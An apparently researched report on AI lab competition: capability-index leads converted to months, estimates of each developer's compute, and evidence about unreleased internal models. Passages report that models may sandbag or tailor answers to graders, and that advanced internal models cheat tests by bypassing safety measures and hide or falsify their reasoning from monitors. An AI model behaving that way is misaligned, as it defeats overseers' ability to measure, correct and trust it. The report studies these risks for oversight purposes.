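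Claude Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is large enough to matter. On a test where Astra scores 50%, Fable 5.2 should score about 74% if the test is as steep as ARC-AGI, or 60% if it is as shallow as WeirdML. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI.

The order depends on the tests, so rival companies can each truthfully advertise the best model in the world. Artificial Analysis's own index also ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. Lee found a similar split for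 GPT-6 Astra, which set a record of 170 points on the mathematics part of the ECI but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software part.

High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Mantell and Stewart describe an earlier round in which models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, but fell short when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

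### Turning a gap into months

Points become months if the pace of progress is known. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. At 14 points a year:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points / 14

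A gap of 2 points therefore corresponds to 1.7 months. In the August data, the leading models' intervals were about 6 points wide, or 5 months. If two models with intervals that wide are 2 points apart, we can't tell from their published scores which is better.

A direct comparison can sometimes show which of two models is ahead when their separate intervals can't. Each interval reflects uncertainty about a model's distance from the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and the newest models share much of that uncertainty. If the scale is off by 2 points at the top, it is off for all of them, and their order doesn't change. Epoch AI's new method takes this into account. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, although only about 3 points separate them. The probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus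 5.5, which had the same rounded score in October, is 72%. These probabilities concern the general ability that the tests measure, so they don't settle which model is better at a particular job.

By the same formula, Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra comes to 4.3 months. But the pace may have changed. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174, and Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, a rate of about 27 points a year. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is just one data point, and a rate calculated from two models can easily mislead.

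Other evidence of faster progress at Anthropic comes from an investigation by METR, which concluded that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

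The public ECI scores allow a rough check of METR's estimate. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 24 points a year from then to Fable 5.2. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, which is close to METR's estimate. METR's time horizons show no similar jump, and it is too early to say whether the whole industry has sped up. If it has, a lead of the same number of points now represents less time. At 28 points a year, a five-point lead lasts about two months.

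The ECI and the time horizon otherwise agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain in it corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, fairly close to the 3.6 months that METR measured.

### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of July 8. Four months after GPT-4's release, Anthropic's new Claude 2 was almost 7 points behind it, equivalent to more than a year of progress at the pace of the time.

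Companies have held the lead for longer than individual models, because they often beat their own records. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI led for seven months, from April to November 2025, with four successive models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days. OpenAI was ahead for the next six months, until Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026. Some of these leads were tiny. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's best model, far less than the margin of error.

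American companies' lead over Chinese ones has lasted longer. Epoch AI's analysis, which covers models up to about the end of 2025, found that every record-setting model since 2023 came from the United States, counting Google DeepMind as American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3, a level that OpenAI had passed about four and a half months earlier. One model doesn't establish a trend, but the gap was then near the low end of its historical range.

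Open-weight models matter for safety because their developers cannot recall them or enforce safeguards on them. Epoch AI estimated that since January 2026 they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months, so the lag in months depends on how it is calculated. Another simple method is to find when a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151, a score Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks.

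### Where the measurements go wrong

Many tests are now too easy to separate the strongest models. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported scores of 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it commissioned from Epoch AI, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On a test like ARC-AGI, Epoch AI's formula predicts a score of 99.4% for a model at 170 points and 99.8% for one at 174, a difference that a single ambiguous question could hide.

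Perfect scores are a further problem because no finite capability corresponds to exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers them to 99.9% before fitting. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99.99% corresponds to 44 points above. A model's scores on other tests reduce the effect of this choice, but Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it still affects the results.

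Testers can check whether a model is only remembering answers from its training data by using material too new to have been in it. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game from nearly a decade ago that they know a lot about, and then its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel is easier, with top human players winning about 95% of runs compared with about 85% on the original. But Astra also did better on the sequel relative to those players, so memory alone can't explain its results.

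Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to get the best out of a model, including the choice of harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes its answers back. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 when the organization behind the test used its standard harness, but 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. OpenAI featured the higher score in its announcement. Neither score is wrong, but comparing two companies' models is unfair if one gets a special harness and the other gets the standard one.

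Spending matters in the same way. On September 9, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equally, at 53 points, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable cost $7.63. With equal budgets, Astra would probably have scored higher.

A newer difficulty is that a model might respond to signs that it is being tested by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, or by tailoring its answers to the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises both concerns about GPT-6.2 Astra and writes that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. He relies on users' experiences and his own judgment, so he can't measure how much the model's scores are affected. Testers can check for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do well, or by briefly training it on the task, and seeing whether its score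 jumps.

Neither the ECI nor the time horizon corrects for test awareness, because both formulas assume that every result reflects the model's full ability. If all models underperformed equally, the ranking might still be correct. Underperformance is a greater danger for safety, since a model that deliberately underperforms on a hacking test would appear to need fewer safeguards than it does.

Release dates also make any lead in months uncertain, because they don't show when a company finished a model or began using it internally. The public got Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, two weeks after Google's partners did, so its date depends on which release counts. The choice matters much more for OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI's data list as published on December 20, 2024, and released on April 16, 2025. By release dates, o1 led for over three months until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. But o1's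 lead lasted three days if o3 counts from its first announcement and the version OpenAI showed then was about as good as the one it later sold.

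## Estimating how much computing power each company uses

Estimates of a developer's computing power complement test scores of its existing models, because compute limits what it can build next. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years in units of electrical power. For the others, Epoch AI has to rely on leaks, company accounts, chip sales and evidence from building sites.

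### Owning compute and using it

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes growth in the compute used for training and research as crucial to improving AI. Chips are also easier to track than ideas, because they are expensive and need buildings and electricity. This is partly why some people want governments to regulate them.

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that use the most compute for frontier AI, but they rent nearly all of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June 30 had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Google, by contrast, owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of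 the world's total, but it rents many of them to other companies and uses others for search and advertising.

A ranking of owners would therefore put Google far ahead and leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all five developers together probably used less than half.

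To add up different chips, Epoch AI compares their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that AI models use heavily:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed / H100's peak speed)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 of an H100.

### From electrical power to chips: OpenAI

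OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the institute converts the 2025 figure into a number of chips. Its software draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and 90% of the results fall inside the published interval.

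| Step | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power OpenAI disclosed | 1,900 megawatts | Fixed |
| Correction for rounding | 0 | −34 to +34 megawatts |
| Correction if the figure includes cooling and other building systems | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Correction for errors in OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **Power for computing equipment** | **1,950 megawatts** | **1,441 to 2,291** |
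| Delay between the sale of a chip and its use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Extra power for equipment outside the servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| **Compute in H100-equivalents** | **1.74 million** | **1.25 to 2.19 million** |

The second correction extends the interval downward the most. OpenAI didn't specify whether its gigawatt figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to the narrower meaning, which is more common in the industry. If OpenAI meant the whole building, the power available for computing would be smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and Epoch AI calculates that the estimate would drop to just over 1 million.

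The next step is to work out which chips used the power. An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power, or 1,453 watts after the 1.14 correction, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. Assuming a longer delay between sale and use would lower the compute estimate, because fewer of the chips would be newer models. The final estimate is about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, between the values for the two generations.

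The same method gives about 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2023 and 386,000 for 2024. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's power rose about tenfold. Its compute rose more, about seventeenfold, because each new generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity. The 2023 figure is less certain than the later ones because rounding power to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts could make it wrong by a quarter, compared with less than 3% for 2025.

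Epoch AI can check these results against reports that OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending by typical rental prices gives 506,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2024, about a third above the estimate from power, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, 6% below it. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 fit the spending reports fairly well. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, although those payments may cover more than computing.

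The method will become harder to apply as OpenAI buys from more chipmakers. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to take 457 megawatts of capacity running on AMD chips. Nvidia's sales alone will therefore no longer indicate what is in OpenAI's data centers.

### From spending to chips: Anthropic in 2024

Nobody has published Anthropic's power capacity for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI starts from press reports that the company spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Because the company was growing, neither annual total gives its rate of spending at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that rate by fitting a growth curve to the two totals, and gets $3.58 billion a year, with a range from $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion.

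It then needs a price. Renting an H100 for a year cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, but Anthropic probably paid less because it signs long contracts and uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI settles on $1.95 per H100-equivalent, with a range from $1.51 to $2.52. A year has 8,760 hours:

$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000 chips, and uncertainty about the price and the spending rate contributes about equally to its width. At a spending rate of $3.58 billion, the estimate is 271,000 chips at the lowest price in the range and 162,000 at the highest.

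### From chip sales to a division's share: Google DeepMind and Meta

Google and Meta own most of their chips, so Epoch AI starts with the chip revenue that their suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, report. It uses company statements and analysts' estimates to divide the chips among buyers, then subtracts chips that are still in storage or awaiting installation. The cloud company CoreWeave once disclosed that installation took about three months, and later that it took weeks.

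For Google, this gives 1.23 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips and 3.73 million of Google's own TPUs at the end of 2025. About 69% of them were running, or 3.42 million. The hard part is estimating how many of those worked for Google DeepMind. Alphabet's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI credits DeepMind with 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

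0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

That comes to 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The two shares are largely guesses, with ranges of 20% to 61% and 40% to 81%. Some evidence supports a large allocation. In 2025 Alphabet reported spending $16.76 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI's whole research budget was $19 billion. Google also pays less for computing because it designs its own chips.

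The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. If so, running Gemini for consumers could use up the rest of the half that doesn't go to Google Cloud, leaving nothing for advertising, maps or translation. Either the estimate is too high or Google measures its 50-50 split in some other way.

Meta poses a similar problem. It had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents running, but it uses many of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI attributes 52% of the total to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range from 33% to 81%. It bases this share partly on a remark on a podcast and calls the choice "pretty rough". After adding about 91,000 H100-equivalents that Meta may have rented, Epoch AI arrives at 996,000.

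### Watching the building sites: SpaceXAI and Project Rainier

Satellite photographs show new buildings and cooling equipment at large data centers, and permits can reveal how much power a site will have. This evidence is most useful for SpaceXAI, because nearly all its chips were at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and the company's owner has disclosed many details to investors.

Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation, together equivalent to 276,000 H100s. The first stage of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX has not disclosed exactly when the second stage started. Epoch AI's model, based on satellite images, showed only the first stage running in January 2026, so the institute gives a one-in-three chance that any of the second was working at the end of December. With some rented compute,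 the total is 635,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 615,000 for the same date, 3% less.

Anthropic's computing power is harder to estimate from sites because the company rents from several suppliers. Amazon built the Project Rainier campus in Indiana for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. An Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 more chips probably also serves Anthropic.

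Extrapolating from one site is risky. Epoch AI used Project Rainier to estimate that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips in total. In March 2026 it switched to Amazon's own disclosures and cut the estimate to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

Other groups follow data centers for different reasons. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) maps Anthropic's compute commitments to estimate pollution and finds that the company could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028.

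### The ranking at the end of 2025

These are the estimates from Epoch AI's September announcement:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

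These estimates are too uncertain to establish whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. OpenAI's interval lies entirely inside DeepMind's, and if the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a 60% chance that OpenAI had more. Anthropic and Meta are also too close to rank with confidence.

The evidence is stronger at the bottom of the table, where SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI almost certainly had more computing power than Anthropic, even though their intervals overlap. The intervals alone suggest a probability of about 90%, but OpenAI had also raised around 50% more money in 2025 and spent more than twice as much on cloud computing.

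Epoch AI's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover quite the same chips. Anthropic's total includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Claude through their cloud services, because Anthropic pays for them. OpenAI's total probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, which would widen its lead over Anthropic.

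### When spending and power disagree

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 relies on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It assumes that about half of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's latest chips, and therefore estimates 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, for a total of 1.19 million. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%.

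Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Assuming both companies paid the same prices and grew at the same pace, Anthropic would have had about 680,000 H100-equivalents, well below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

OpenAI's bias can't explain why its memo conflicts with the spending evidence. OpenAI was promoting its compute advantage to investors, as taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's compute. But the memo's figure for Anthropic is higher than Anthropic's spending suggests. If OpenAI did understate it, the true gap between the two estimates is even wider.

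Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic grew mostly late in the year, so a year-end power figure would reflect more of that growth than annual spending would. Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing casts doubt on this explanation. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that the filing lists $4.381 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2025. If the press figure for the full year counts the same costs, about 36% of the spending fell in the last quarter. Steady growth at Anthropic's pace would have put 35% there, so the spending was not unusually concentrated late in the year.

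Cheaper chips are a better explanation. For both sets of figures to fit, Anthropic would have had to pay about 40% less than OpenAI for the same amount of compute. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's newest TPUs cost 44% less to own and run than comparable Nvidia chips, and Anthropic uses many TPUs and Trainium chips. Differences in accounting may also explain some of the gap.

Evidence from the building sites also supports the higher estimate. Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi alone could account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic was renting large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. A total of 680,000 would leave little or no room for those rented chips, so the memo's estimate is probably closer to the truth despite its origin.

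### Figures for 2026

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses reached $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Of that, $9.86 billion came in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion in 2026, about triple its 2025 total.

Converting these sums into chips is harder than it was for 2024 because prices vary so much. Sacra notes that Anthropic bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. From October, Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes these are Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. The price is therefore roughly $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, more than twice that used in the 2024 calculation. Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $1.95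 an hour, but only 1 million at $4.50. The true figure is probably between the two, since Anthropic already had about 1.2 million at the end of 2025.

Power forecasts avoid the problem of prices. In the spring, some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that, with more efficient chips, this would mean another fourfold rise in compute. If the forecasts are right, Anthropic will have caught up with OpenAI.

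A company's total can change quickly, as SpaceXAI's has. The two Colossus sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, but SpaceX had rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. Google's contract would reduce that to roughly 800,000, though Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027.

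The much larger numbers in the news refer to contracts for future years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported commitments of up to that amount from Anthropic's October filing. Eight days later, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported a total of $895.4 billion from an amended version. OpenAI has leased a campus planned for 10 gigawatts, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). The campus would have five times the power of all the data centers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

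Some of this capacity may arrive late or never. *IPO前的军备竞赛* (龙) reports that either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their agreement with 90 days' notice, and also lists shortages of parts, local opposition and slow grid connections as obstacles. In September, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of just 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were behind schedule. Hutcheson (2026) thinks money is less likely to hold them back in the short run (*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*).

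### What a total leaves out

Two developers with the same amount of compute may do very different amounts of research. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving customers in 2025, and gave research a larger share in 2024. A company that suddenly gains many customers could double its compute without running more experiments.

Research compute matters more for the pace of progress. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple model in which progress depends on research labor, whether human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

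progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by 37%. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute to keep up with more productive researchers, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research.

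Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and gives the company's own figures as an example. During one week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and research led by AI about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are the company's own estimates, and they depend on what it counts as safety work.

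Compute totals also don't measure how well a company uses its chips. Epoch AI counts all the chips available to a developer, including idle ones, and rates them by peak speed. Real performance can grow at a different rate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Better methods can make up for fewer chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogs 36 pretraining improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and notes that such improvements have greatly reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Meta had about five-sixths as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its best model was seven points behind Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index the following August.

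The size of a data center also does not show what a company is training there. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed the next year used 32,000 of these chips, for a model called Llama 4 Behemoth that Meta never released.

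## Finding out about models that have not been released

A company's chips and spending give some indication of what it will build next, but its own staff may use the new model for months before anyone outside can test it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they may never release some of them. Scores for public models therefore understate how capable frontier AI already is. For a long time outsiders could learn about unreleased models only from company statements, staff and leaks. Since October 2026 a few evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a more limited version of this arrangement in November.

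### How far ahead the internal models are

Developers have to test a model before they release it, and a better model also helps their staff build the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples of models being used in AI development. Anthropic's staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of that model's development, and OpenAI's researchers used their coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex.

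The delay before release can make comparisons between companies misleading. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index usually rise 4.7 points in four months, about as long as the delay before o3's release. That is almost as much as Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra, so a company whose released model trails by five points could have an equally good model in-house. On METR's time-horizon trend, a model four months ahead could also complete tasks about twice as long.

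Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company was using on July 15, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), employees used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains but doesn't intend to release.

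By November the gap between public and unreleased models seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can release them safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

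Mills's sources gave two reasons why control is getting harder. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at passing them by cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. Monitoring is also weakening, because developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

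OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company. In these replies, neither company denied that much stronger models exist.

The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test scores, so the size of the gap remains uncertain. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. Anyone can check a proof without access to the model. These results show that the unreleased models are extremely good at mathematics, but they don't measure how far ahead the models are at hacking or AI research.

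Much less is known about Google DeepMind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, run from February 16 to March 16, 2026, of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to an automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, these models were not significantly ahead of the best publicly documented ones. A machine-written summary is weak evidence, and "publicly documented" can include models that a company has described but not released. The study also predates Gemini 4, so the current gap between Google's internal and released models is unknown.

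### How much each kind of source is worth

The table ranks the sources on unreleased models by how much an outsider can learn from them and how far to trust it.

| Rank | Source | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Embedded evaluators | Independent people with access to internal documents, staff and models | The company can remove passages from their reports |
| 2 | Company statements | Facts that only the company knows | The company chooses what to tell |
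| 3 | Private reports to regulators | Regular summaries of the risks of internal use | The public can't read them, and officials depend on what the company tells them |
| 4 | Named staff and whistleblowers | First-hand knowledge from people who risk their careers | They can seldom publish evidence |
| 5 | Leaks and anonymous sources | Facts that the company wanted to keep quiet | Readers can't judge the source's motives or what is missing |
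| 6 | Indirect signs | Data that anyone can follow over time | Several explanations usually fit |

Company statements are most credible when they go against the company's interests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A delay costs revenue, so OpenAI probably meant the warning. But the warning also advertised how powerful the model might be, and Artificial Analysis was publishing scores for Astra three weeks later.

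California requires companies to file private reports on the risks of internal use. These reports would rank higher if outsiders could read them, but for now a tracker can only note that a company has to file them.

Statements that staff make under their own names are good evidence of what people in a company believe. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that concern rises with seniority. Hubinger's agreement counts for more than a second resignation would, because he still had a job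 at Anthropic to lose. But none of the three published test results, so outsiders can learn little from their statements about what any particular model can do.

Leaks are more useful when a tracker can compare them with other evidence. The leaked OpenAI memo on Anthropic's electrical power, for example, came from a rival with a motive to mislead, but its figure was consistent with the evidence from building sites.

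Indirect signs of an unreleased model include job advertisements, purchases of computing power and changes in how staff work, such as OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents. Epoch AI measures this use by its value at customer prices, and found in October that it was doubling about monthly. Epoch AI fitted a trend whose slope can change at certain dates, called breakpoints. A breakpoint might mark when researchers got a better model, which an outsider could otherwise learn only from a leak.

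However, the data can't show which model the researchers were using or how good it was. Use might also rise because managers encourage it, or because new software makes it easier to run many agents at once. If researchers switched to a model that costs twice as much, the measured value would double even if they gave it the same amount of work. An unreleased model has no customer price, so valuing its use requires assuming one. The finding is therefore only a hint about OpenAI's unreleased models.

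### What developers could disclose

Trackers would have to infer less if developers reported directly on their internal use of models. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important systems, even if customers can use the same model. Questions limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that helps train its successor.

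Their questions fall into four categories, each with a benefit and a risk. Several concern misalignment, where a model pursues goals or uses methods its developer doesn't want.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their scores on a few benchmarks; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can see sudden jumps and the pace of progress | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up their own research |
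| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Outsiders can judge how much harm an accident might do | The company reveals its methods and may attract bad publicity |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses, and the public gets some assurance | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn how to evade the safeguards |
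| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Outsiders can check for dangers such as misuse by insiders | The company may avoid looking for faults, or excuse them by pointing to a worse rival |

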